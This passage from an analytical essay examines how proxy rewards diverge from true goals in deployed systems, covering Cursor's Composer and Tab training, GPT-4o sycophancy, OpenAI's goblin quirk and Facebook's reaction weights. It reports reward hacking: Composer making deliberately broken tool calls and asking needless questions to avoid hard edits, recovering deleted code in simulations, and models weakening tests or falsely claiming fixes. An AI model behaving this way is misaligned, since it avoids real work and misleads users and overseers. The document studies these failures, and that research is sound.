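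The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. GitHub has published similar figures for releases of its own edit-prediction model, which it trained using another model's grades instead of users' reactions. If all these changes are relative and both companies calculate acceptance rate as accepted suggestions divided by suggestions made, multiplying the new-to-old ratios of suggestions and acceptance rate gives the ratio of accepted suggestions.

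| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Programmers using the new Tab model accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to read. That is probably a real improvement, but smaller than "28% higher" might suggest. Of GitHub's three releases, the November one had the largest rise in acceptance rate, although users apparently accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before.

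GitHub had already tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to its *The road to better completions*. Mozannar and colleagues had seen a similar bias in their simulation. GitHub began to optimize for other measures too, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version of its reinforcement learning then produced long completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary commentary. It doesn't specify which reward caused the padding, but any count of characters gives a useless comment the same credit as working code of the same length.

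### A new version every five hours

Cursor trained Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes each recorded action more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The calculation is only correct for actions that the current model took, so Cursor needs new user reactions after each update. It gets them by releasing new versions throughout the day. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

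Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for Composer:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
5. It runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, a benchmark drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions, to look for significant regressions.
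6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and the loop starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor wants live data because a simulated computer can be quite realistic, but users are much harder to simulate.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. He said live training can't create a model from scratch, because users won't use a bad one and so won't give feedback. Cursor does most of the training beforehand, in simulated coding sessions.

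Simulation also lets the model attempt the same task many times. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the two failures were poor attempts, but if only two succeed, the task is hard. A live request allows only one attempt, so training may penalize the model mainly because the task was hard. This can teach the model to avoid hard tasks, which Composer learned to do in two ways.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a set format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

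Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. A broken call is worth 0 because the example is discarded, so it is the better choice. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a real attempt becomes the better choice.

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if scored −1 |
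|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Before the fix, breaking the call was a better strategy than making a real attempt on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. After the fix, a real attempt was better whenever success was possible.

The model could learn to make broken calls even though its trainers threw those examples away. Each penalty made real attempts less likely on tasks of that kind. Because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to one, broken calls could become more likely without any update directly favouring them. For example, if the model starts with 95% real attempts and 5% broken calls, the odds are 19 to 1. Halving those odds five times raises the share of broken calls to 63%. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but this process doesn't require any intention to cheat.

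Discarding these examples would also have made the model look better. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1, and that 70 of 100 requests have an 80% chance of success while the other 30 have a 20% chance. A model that attempts them all completes 62 on average, with an average reward of 0.24. A model that makes broken calls on the 30 hard requests completes only 56 on average, but its average reward on the remaining examples is 0.60.

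The repair is harder to apply in long sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward, so the model learns little from it. For that version, Cursor inserted a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. Then, at that step only, it trained the model to reproduce those probabilities without the hint.

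### Questions in place of edits

The second fault arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

With the same rewards as before, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2, lower than the 0 for a question. A question is sometimes the right response, so Cursor couldn't solve this by treating every question as a failure. Most users would rather have a question if the request is ambiguous and their answer would raise the chance of success from 40% to 80%, but a question about a clear request only wastes their time. A fixed penalty of 0.3 per question would make the model edit whenever its chance of success was above 35%, whether or not the request was clear, and a higher penalty would bring back hasty edits.

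Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, so the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilized, but it hasn't explained what it changed.

Testing each version before release is a weak defence against a decline like this. If each of 100 successive versions edited 0.5% less often than the last, editing would fall by 39% in about three weeks, yet no single version would show a significant regression. A model that never edited anything would even pass Cursor's evaluation for over-eager editing, which, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), uses questions that the model should answer without changing the code. That evaluation is more useful alongside Cursor's other tests, which include a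 separate test of how Composer handles ambiguous requests and a main benchmark that requires substantial edits.

### Three better numbers

Cursor compared a version of Composer 1.5 trained in this way with the existing one in an A/B test.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

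All three changes are in the direction users would want. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting levels, margins of error or the length of the test. If the percentages are relative, a starting level of 80% for edits that persisted would have risen to 81.8%, and a starting level of 10% for answers that drew a dissatisfied reply would have fallen to 9.7%.

These measures are closer to what programmers want than the acceptance rate is, but they are still proxies. An edit can persist because it works, because nobody has looked at it again or because the programmer abandoned the project. Counting complaints misses dissatisfied users who fix the code themselves or switch to another model. A faster answer saves time only if it is as good as the slower one.

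Asking questions instead of editing could also improve all three numbers. Suppose 60 requests are easy and 90% of edits to them persist, while 40 are hard and only 50% of edits persist. A model that edits in every case gets a persistence rate of 74%, with 74 lasting edits. A model that edits only on the easy requests and asks questions on the hard ones gets 90%, with 54 lasting edits. Users will mostly answer the questions, and their answers needn't count as dissatisfied follow-ups. A question also usually takes less time to write than an edit. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's results, but the published table doesn't include the editing rate, which would help to rule it out.

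The A/B test may also have relied on the same flawed measures as the training. Cursor probably derives rewards from whether edits persist and whether users send dissatisfied replies. If so, the test confirms that training improved those measures, but not that the model became more useful. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

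Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores data. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are "less forgiving".

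Training on live users' reactions can work better than training in a simulation when users notice a fault and their negative reactions lower the model's reward. For example, code that crashes immediately will draw a complaint, and a model trained on complaints will write less of it. A fixed set of tests might miss the crash.

Cursor's own two cases are less encouraging, because the model learned to avoid hard work both times even though real users were present. People whose requests ended in a broken call probably noticed, but Cursor had discarded those examples. The company's monitoring revealed the problem with the clarifying questions. Engineers can also monitor simulated training. Cursor used automated monitoring to discover that Composer 2.5 had solved some simulated tasks by recovering deleted code from leftover files, in one case by decompiling Java bytecode.

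The argument fails for faults that users reward.

| Fault | User's likely reaction | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| The code crashes immediately | Complains or deletes it | Discourages the fault |
| The code has a hidden security hole | Keeps it | Encourages the fault |
| The model weakens a test so that it passes | Is pleased to see the test pass | Encourages the fault |
| The model wrongly reports that it has fixed a bug | Thanks it, unless they check | Encourages the fault |

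The last case resembles the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. Programmers can check more than those simulated users could, but they don't always. METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI has saved them time.

The short training cycle makes this problem worse. Users currently react within about an hour of an edit, so a five-hour cycle can use their reactions. If a bug appears three weeks later, the model that wrote it may be 100 versions out of date, and Cursor is trying to avoid training on old versions' behaviour. The fastest signals are therefore the easiest to train on, although slower ones are often better evidence of whether the code was good. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours at a time, so users will judge finished work instead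 of single edits. Their feedback would be rarer but better informed, and Cassano says the training cycle will have to lengthen again.

Another way to use reactions more carefully is to judge whether the user was right. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system for a different coding assistant that treats each user reply as a verdict on the model's previous answer. For instance, a user who rephrases a request is implicitly rejecting that answer. The system records whether the verdict was favourable and, separately, whether it was reasonable. If the assistant followed its instructions correctly and the user objected anyway, the verdict is negative but unreasonable. The same label could in principle be applied to undeserved praise, such as thanks for fixing a bug that is still there. That would require a judge who checks the code more carefully than the user did, and even a careful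 judge may miss a bug that only appears later.

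## How long the gaps went unnoticed

OpenAI recognized within three days that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Facebook counted an angry reaction as more than a like for about three years. The two periods aren't comparable, because OpenAI's ends when it noticed the fault and Facebook's ends when it removed the fault.

A fair comparison needs five dates for each gap: when the company deployed the flawed proxy, when somebody first warned about it, when the company recognized the gap (by measuring it or inferring it from other evidence), when it corrected the fault, and when the public learned of it. The detection lag is the time from deployment to recognition.

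| Gap | Deployment | First known warning | Recognition | Correction | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's watch-time target | 2012 | Unknown | Unknown | 2016 | 2019 or earlier |
| Hospital software that predicted cost | Unknown | Unknown | 2019 or earlier | Unknown | 2019 |
| Facebook's weight on angry reactions | 2017 | Around launch | 2019 | September 2020 | October 2021 |
| Facebook's weight on comments and reshares | January 2018 | Unknown | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020, in part | September 2021 |
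| ChatGPT's flattery in general | Late March 2025 or earlier | March 2025 | End of April 2025 | August 2025 | End of April 2025 |
| The April 2025 update alone | 24 April 2025 | Before launch | 27 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 |
| ChatGPT's goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | November 2025 | Mid-March 2026, in part | 29 April 2026 |

Cursor has given no dates for the two faults that Composer learned, so they can't be compared. For the other cases, apart from the hospital software, the dates give these intervals:

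| Gap | Deployment to recognition | Recognition to correction | Deployment to public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's watch-time target | Unknown | Unknown (about 4 years for both stages together) | At most about 7 years |
| Facebook's weight on angry reactions | 1 to 3 years | 9 to 20 months | 4 to 5 years |
| Facebook's weight on comments and reshares | About 6 months | About 21 months, for a partial fix | 3 years 8 months |
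| ChatGPT's flattery in general | At least a month | 3 to 4 months | At least a month |
| The April 2025 update alone | 3 days | 2 days | 5 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Under a month, if they began with GPT-5.1 | About 4 months, for a partial fix | 5 to 6 months |

### Which gap the three days measure

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) places OpenAI's first statement about the April update late on 29 April. OpenAI publicly explained the update less than a week after rolling it out.

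That is only true of the faults the April update added. OpenAI rolled back to a late-March version that also flattered users, and didn't replace it with GPT-5 until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the strange emails Sam Altman and other leaders received in March came from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few deputies and asked them to look into it. If some of the emails arrived before the late-March version, the fault must predate that version.

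The emails were an ambiguous warning because the people who wrote them were delighted with ChatGPT. The first warning could also be dated to 2020, when OpenAI's own policy staff argued about emotionally vulnerable people using its technology through Replika, a companion app, or to 2021, when a researcher described the risk of sycophantic models. Those warnings were about a kind of harm, and nobody could have used them to predict which update would cause it.

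### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates another reward fault. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, these increases didn't look especially alarming.

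With GPT-5.4, OpenAI staff and users noticed a bigger rise in mentions of creatures such as goblins, and OpenAI found the source in a second analysis. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its answers mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other ChatGPT answers. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

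That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over, partly because later training reused the model's own answers as examples, including ones that mentioned goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI resorted to an instruction that suppressed the mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

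This gap was among the easiest to measure, because a computer can count a word in every answer, whereas a grader has to judge flattery. OpenAI still took about four months to get from the first count to the first fix, probably in part because the mentions of goblins seemed harmless.

### What makes each stage longer

Some faults go unnoticed because they give nobody a reason to complain. Machine-learning engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described bugs that slightly reduce accuracy and that neither tests nor production systems catch. One engineer mentioned a data source in which half the values had been missing for a "long time". A small loss is visible only by comparison, and a company that gives a new ranker to every user has no other users to compare them with. The loss is even harder to notice when the change is gradual. If the true outcome takes a long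 time to appear, the gap cannot be detected before then.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. Even if every one of them had switched from approving of ChatGPT to disapproving, overall approval would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points. (The estimate doesn't show how many would have had such symptoms anyway.)

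Someone has to be responsible for following up on warnings. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

When developers evaluate a system by the same signal they used to train it, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings, the gap between the proxy and the true objective can go unnoticed indefinitely. Running the April A/B test for another month would mostly have produced more evidence that users liked the model.

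Once a company recognizes the gap, the usual obstacle to fixing it is that the fix would reduce something the company values, such as engagement at Facebook or technical gains at OpenAI. A crisis can quickly make a company more willing to accept that loss. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook had weighted live video by as much as 600 times to encourage people to use it. According to an internal document they cite, this helped several low-quality videos go viral extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 immediately after the Capitol riot of January 2021. The article doesn't date the document, so the delay before the cap is unknown.

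Disclosure can take the longest, because companies rarely have to publish such faults. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", when it was weighting them five times as much. The public learned the actual weighting four years later, and only because Frances Haugen had disclosed internal documents.

### Not knowing, and knowing without acting

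The angry reaction kept its weight for a long time, and the explanation differs between two periods. In the first, which lasted one to three years, Facebook had suspicions but no finding. An employee had raised the problem around launch, but employees at a large company raise many problems, and it's clear only in hindsight which ones are right, so it would be unfair to treat the warning as proof that Facebook knew. The warning was still a good reason to check which posts drew angry reactions, which the company seems not to have done until 2019.

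Techdirt proposed a milder headline for the story, in which Facebook's heavy weighting of new emojis had "unintended consequences". That describes 2017 fairly but fits the end of 2019 much less well. By then Facebook knew about the consequences. Its data scientists had reported their findings, including that political figures were exploiting the angry reaction, and the company had chosen to keep that reaction's weight at four likes despite proposals to lower it or remove the button.

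The April update to GPT-4o is harder to classify because OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts before anyone had measured the fault. The three-day detection lag starts at rollout, so it excludes that decision.

Better measurement shortens only the time it takes to notice a gap, not the time it takes to fix it. At the end of 2019, Facebook's data scientists had noticed the gap but lacked the authority to change the formula.

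### Studies of detection time

There seems to be no systematic study of how long proxy gaps go unnoticed, but several studies measure similar delays for other AI failures. The largest, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), collected 9,001 incidents of harm from three public databases. Where both dates were known, the median delay between the start of the harm and the incident's record date in the database was 117 days. A quarter of these delays were 5 days or less, and a quarter were 485 days or more. They measure how long incidents took to enter the public record, and a company may have known much sooner. AI companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that the study could match to company filings.

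In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) estimated detection times for 36 public failures of deployed AI systems. The median was 2 hours for infrastructure faults, such as a server running out of memory, and 720 hours (30 days) for faults in the evaluation itself. Evaluation faults plausibly take longer to detect, since a misleading metric doesn't set off an alarm the way a crash does. But only five cases were evaluation faults, and one person labelled the whole dataset. The paper also defines evaluation faults as ones that monitoring misses, which partly builds slow detection into the category.

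*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a single AI agent system, reports that silent failures took 10 to 100 times longer to detect than to repair. People found about 70% of them by reading the system's output. The goblins, too, were discovered partly because a researcher had noticed a few in the model's answers.

The proxy gaps in the table don't follow that 10-to-100 pattern. Facebook took about six months to recognize that users thought their feeds were getting worse, then about 21 months to make a partial correction. Even for the April update, detection took only slightly longer than correction. A likely reason is that fixing an ordinary bug takes little more than an engineer's time, whereas correcting a proxy may mean giving up some of what the proxy measures.

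### Why the known cases look quicker than they were

This table necessarily leaves out the gaps that nobody has found yet, which include the longest delays. *FailureAtlas* (2026) argues that silent failures in AI infrastructure are scarce in the records because most deployments cannot detect them, not necessarily because they are rare.

Failures that are noticed quickly also tend to be better documented. Users complain at once, the company can trace the problem to a particular release, and the engineers still remember what they changed. When a fault is discovered after five years, the people involved may have left, and nobody may know when it began.

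In a hypothetical example, companies deploy ten flawed proxies on the same day. Four of the flaws come to light after 1 month, three after 12 months and three after 60 months. The table shows what a researcher would find two years after deployment if companies had published dates for all four of the 1-month cases but only one of the three 12-month cases.

| Cases included | Number | Average detection lag |
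|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 22 months |
| Those discovered within two years | 7 | 5.7 months |
| Those discovered and dated | 5 | 3.2 months |

Even with every individual case correct, the researcher would report an average of about three months when the true average is nearly two years.

Small differences in how likely cases are to be recorded can add up. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database: someone detects the harm, recognizes AI as the cause, records it, and reports it; the database picks up the report; and the incident falls within the database's scope. If a sudden, dramatic failure has an 80% chance of passing each filter and a slow, diffuse one has a 50% chance, about 26% of the dramatic failures get through but only 1.6% of the diffuse ones.

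The bias can also favour long delays, because a company that ignores a problem for years is more newsworthy than one that fixes it in a week. Facebook's dates are unusually complete because of a leak. The real distribution of delays could therefore differ from the table's in ways that no simple multiplier would correct.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when recent infections haven't yet reached the official count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes borrowing their solution, called nowcasting, which estimates the usual reporting delay and scales up recent counts accordingly. For example, if half of all incidents take more than 117 days to reach a database, the count of those that began 117 days ago is half complete and should be doubled. Nowcasting corrects for late reports but can't recover gaps that nobody ever reports, and a gap could easily go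 unreported if the proxy misleads the system's owner without upsetting its users.

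## Which experimental findings the deployed cases bear out

The experiments with a known true reward produced five findings, all of which assume that the true reward stays fixed. Deployed products provide much better tests of some of these findings than of others.

| Claim from the experiments | Closest deployed test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and true reward rise together, then part | Two chatbots at Meta | Partial support |
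| More capable systems exploit a flawed proxy more | None | No test |
| The change can be abrupt | GPT-4o's April 2025 update | No test |
| Comparison with a trusted policy can reveal the change, though unreliably | GPT-4o's expert testers | Weak support |
| Wrong weights do less harm than a wrong concept | All the cases together | No test |
| The true reward is fixed | X's feed and Google's ads | Contradicted |

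### Rise and then fall

Most of the deployed cases include only one or two measurements of the true objective. Milli and colleagues observed Twitter's ranker once, and OpenAI has published no sycophancy scores for its spring 2025 versions of GPT-4o. Two papers from Meta come closer to providing enough measurements to plot a curve.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these "love reactions". They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight on the predicted reactions and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to the three versions.

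| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a love reaction to close a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight on love reactions, it sometimes did so in every turn. Helpfulness fell by about 0.4 points for each extra percentage point of love reactions at the first increase in weight, and by about 0.7 points at the second. The paper's claim of up to 28% more love reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness.

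This is only half of the expected curve, because helpfulness never rose. The baseline had already been trained for helpfulness and may have started near its peak, whereas Gao and colleagues started from a model that had not been optimized for their true reward. Helpfulness may also have fallen partly because adding a third reward cut its share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, which gave the chatbot less training in being helpful. The helpfulness score is itself the output of a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and it doesn't measure whether users were better off.

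The second paper has a clearer rise and fall, though its outcome is further from users' interests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The proxy was win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred a new version's answers to the previous version's. The outcome was engagement in a seven-day A/B test. Successful versions typically had win rates of 50–65%. Version 11 raised use per active user by 18.2%. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7%, but use per active user fell by 2.9%.

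Nie and colleagues attribute version 12's failure to overoptimization of the reward model, and their other data fit Gao and colleagues' explanation of overoptimization. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56–58% of the time on the three later batches. It had become unreliable on conversations unlike those in its training data. Still, version 12 was one failure among eight releases, and it differed from the others in several ways, including heavy use of emojis. Because Meta was trying to raise engagement, the paper can show a gap between the reward model and engagement, but not between engagement and users' benefit.

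The love-reaction chatbot's reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts are a poor measure of help. Gao and colleagues studied only errors in predicting the labels, so their experiment does not cover this gap between the label and the true objective.

Han and colleagues also bear out Pan and colleagues' finding that a positive correlation between proxy and true reward does not rule out hacking. Love and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet training for love lowered helpfulness. Pan and colleagues add in their appendix that the pairs of proxy and true reward with very high correlations did not lead to hacking, and the pairs with negative correlations led to the most. The correlation is therefore worth computing, even though a merely positive one gives little protection.

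Plotting a full curve requires at least four settings, and an outcome that users care about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes suitable randomized trials, in which researchers varied in small steps how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user and measured the effects on wellbeing over time. They set the behaviour directly instead of training a model on a proxy. A company could apply the same design to a proxy by training ten versions of a model with different weights on a rating and following each version's users for several months.

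### More capable systems

None of the deployed cases compares a weaker and a stronger system tuned to the same proxy. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and much less sycophantic, but OpenAI had also changed the proxy by adding a sycophancy score to the training reward, so the comparison doesn't clearly count against the claim. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the claim, but OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused the model's own answers, and that could happen without any gain in capability.

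The survey by Wang and colleagues sets out to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". The claim that it gets worse is still untested in products, and results from testbeds conflict.

Meta may have had the models it needed for a test, because Nie and colleagues developed 405-billion-parameter models by the same process as the 70-billion-parameter ones, but deployed only the smaller ones because they were cheaper to run. A company could train both sizes on the same fixed reward model, give each to a random group of users, and compare how far engagement or satisfaction fell short of the reward model's predictions. It would have to match the two on optimization pressure, because a larger model may move further from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

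### Sudden changes

Users noticed the flattery within days of the GPT-4o update, but this doesn't make it a phase transition in Pan and colleagues' sense. Users went from one finished model to another without seeing the stages between, and OpenAI had combined several changes in the release. Sycophancy could have increased steadily throughout training and still have seemed sudden to users.

Whether the chatbot trained on love reactions changed abruptly or gradually depends on the measure. Han and colleagues recorded no visible reward hacking at weights of 0 and 0.1 but recorded it at 0.3, which looks abrupt. The change looks more gradual when measured by the share of answers containing "bye", which had already nearly tripled at 0.1 and made more than half of its total rise before anyone saw hacking. Similarly, emoji use in Nie and colleagues' model had jumped by version 11, when engagement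 was still rising, so part of version 12's behaviour had appeared a release earlier.

These examples don't contradict the four sudden drops in the simulators, because Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network and the two Meta papers didn't. The examples do suggest that some changes that look sudden to users have measurable precursors. AI developers usually save copies of a model during training, so OpenAI could score copies of the April model for sycophancy to see whether the behaviour grew steadily or appeared all at once.

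### Comparison with an earlier version

OpenAI's expert testers compared the April update with what they knew of earlier models, and some felt that it was slightly off. The A/B test, which relied on the same kind of approval as the training, didn't reveal a problem. This supports the finding that comparison with a trusted version can reveal problems. It also suggests that the comparison should use a standard that the training hasn't already optimized, a condition the simulator experiments didn't test.

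One correct warning is weak evidence that the testers are reliable, though. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty releases and 30% of sound ones. Of 100 releases, they would be uneasy about 8 faulty and 27 sound ones, so only 23% of their warnings would be right. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, nobody can compare the testers with Pan and colleagues' detectors, whose scores counted false alarms as well as hits.

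Nie and colleagues now use a rule that resembles those detectors. They treat a win rate above 65% over the previous version as a red flag and aim for about 60%. They also watch for disagreement between two reward models. For version 12, the model trained on user traffic gave a win rate of 70.7%, while the one trained on internal traffic gave 43.7%, meaning the old version won more often. The disagreement is probably the better sign, because a very high win rate could also come from a real improvement, and rejecting it would then hold back the best release. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limits and raised engagement again, but Meta based the limits on a single failure, and three good releases could have followed it without them.

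Comparison with the previous version also misses any fault that both share, as with the GPT-4o version that OpenAI went back to.

### Weights, concept and scope

Pan and colleagues divided proxy errors into wrong weights, wrong concept and wrong scope. Most of the deployed cases fit one of these categories, but often only if we interpret them in a debatable way.

| Proxy | Best fit | Grounds for dispute |
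|---|---|---|
| Cost of care, for medical need | Concept | Few |
| Queries per user at Bing | Concept | Could be scope, since later visits would have revealed the fault |
| Predicted engagement with political tweets | Concept | A lower weight on replies might have been enough |
| Facebook's points for comments and reshares | Scope: the survey behind them left out people who only read | Lowering one reshare term also helped |
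| Facebook's angry reaction | Weights | Facebook finally set the weight to zero, which suggests a wrong concept |
| Thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o | Concept | OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which suggests weights |
| Acceptance of code suggestions | Concept | Few |
| Merged pull requests | Scope: testing, release and use come later | A merge also came to mean less as human review declined |
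| Composer's discarded broken calls | Scope | Few |
| The reward for a nerdy style | None | Could be concept, if the reward was for odd vocabulary |

The angry reaction shows why the categories overlap. If a formula includes a term that shouldn't be there, one can say either that it has the wrong concept or that the term's weight should be zero. This didn't matter much in the simulators, because Pan and colleagues had written down the true reward and could see which terms it contained. Nobody has such a list for a social media feed. The love-reaction chatbot shows that concept and weight can also act together, because a signal with the wrong concept did modest harm at a weight of 0.1 and much more at 0.3.

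The goblin case doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' scheme, because OpenAI did want a nerdy style and the reward scored some answers too highly for mentioning creatures. A reward learned from examples can target the right thing and still score particular answers wrongly. Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies as formulas, so they didn't need a category for this kind of error, but such a category would cover Gao and colleagues' whole experiment and version 12 of Meta's character model.

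Wrong concepts are the most common entry in the table, but this doesn't confirm that they do more harm. Researchers have no common scale for comparing untreated illness with an annoying chatbot. The public record of deployed systems also leaves out harmless mistakes, which three of Pan and colleagues' four wrong weights turned out to be. If a company slightly misjudges the weight on comments and nothing bad follows, the mistake never becomes a case.

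### A standard that stays fixed

The deployed cases most clearly contradict the assumption that the true reward doesn't change. Google's long tests changed how willing users were to click on ads, and X's ranked feed changed whom its users followed and some of their political views. Both experiments were randomized, so the systems caused the changes.

Even when nobody's preferences change, two reasonable measures of what is good for users can disagree. People had to be paid to leave Facebook but felt slightly better without it, and participants preferred a flattering chatbot that made them less willing to apologize. A researcher who wants to draw a curve of true reward therefore has to choose one measure.

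Evaluators can probably treat users' tastes as fixed in a two-week test of a video ranker, because the measured shifts are small even after several weeks, but not in an assessment of years of use. If surveyed satisfaction rises over five years, the recommender may have improved, users may have come to like what it shows them, or the people who disliked it may have left. Findings from testbeds should carry over best to objectives that the system can't change, such as finding the hospital patients who are already ill.

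### When ratings and engagement rise together

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that with survey-trained ranking for short videos, high survey ratings and total engagement each rose by about 5%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. This is evidence against the simple trade-off that the simulator results might suggest, in which a company can make users happier only by giving up some engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from a seven-day test on a short-video platform, where questionnaire satisfaction and watch time both increased.

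One reason may be that the old rankers made avoidable mistakes. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal. An answer about returning also improved predictions of who would come back, especially for users with little history. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for those users and from 0.83 to 0.86 for users overall. When a ranker has little data on someone, better information can help it find videos that the person both enjoys and watches.

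The model of Kleinberg and colleagues can produce both this result and a trade-off. In the table, the values for an item and for the user's time are the same as before, q stands for continuing interest, and p is the chance of being hooked.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to engagement, with poor predictions | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Survey answers added | 0.92 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
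| Then tuned harder for long visits | 0.92 | 0.80 | 16.5 | 2.3 |

These numbers are invented. The first change replaces some videos that hook viewers with better ones, while the second only makes the videos harder to stop watching. Whether a company sees a trade-off depends on what it changes and how good its ranker already was.

To reproduce Meta's result, a testbed would have to differ from the usual experiment, which trains a new agent on one proxy and then looks up the true reward. Researchers would start with a ranker already tuned to engagement using imperfect predictions, then add a second proxy learned from a small number of survey answers. The simulated users would need separate values for what they watch and what they are glad to have watched, and they would have to be able to leave.

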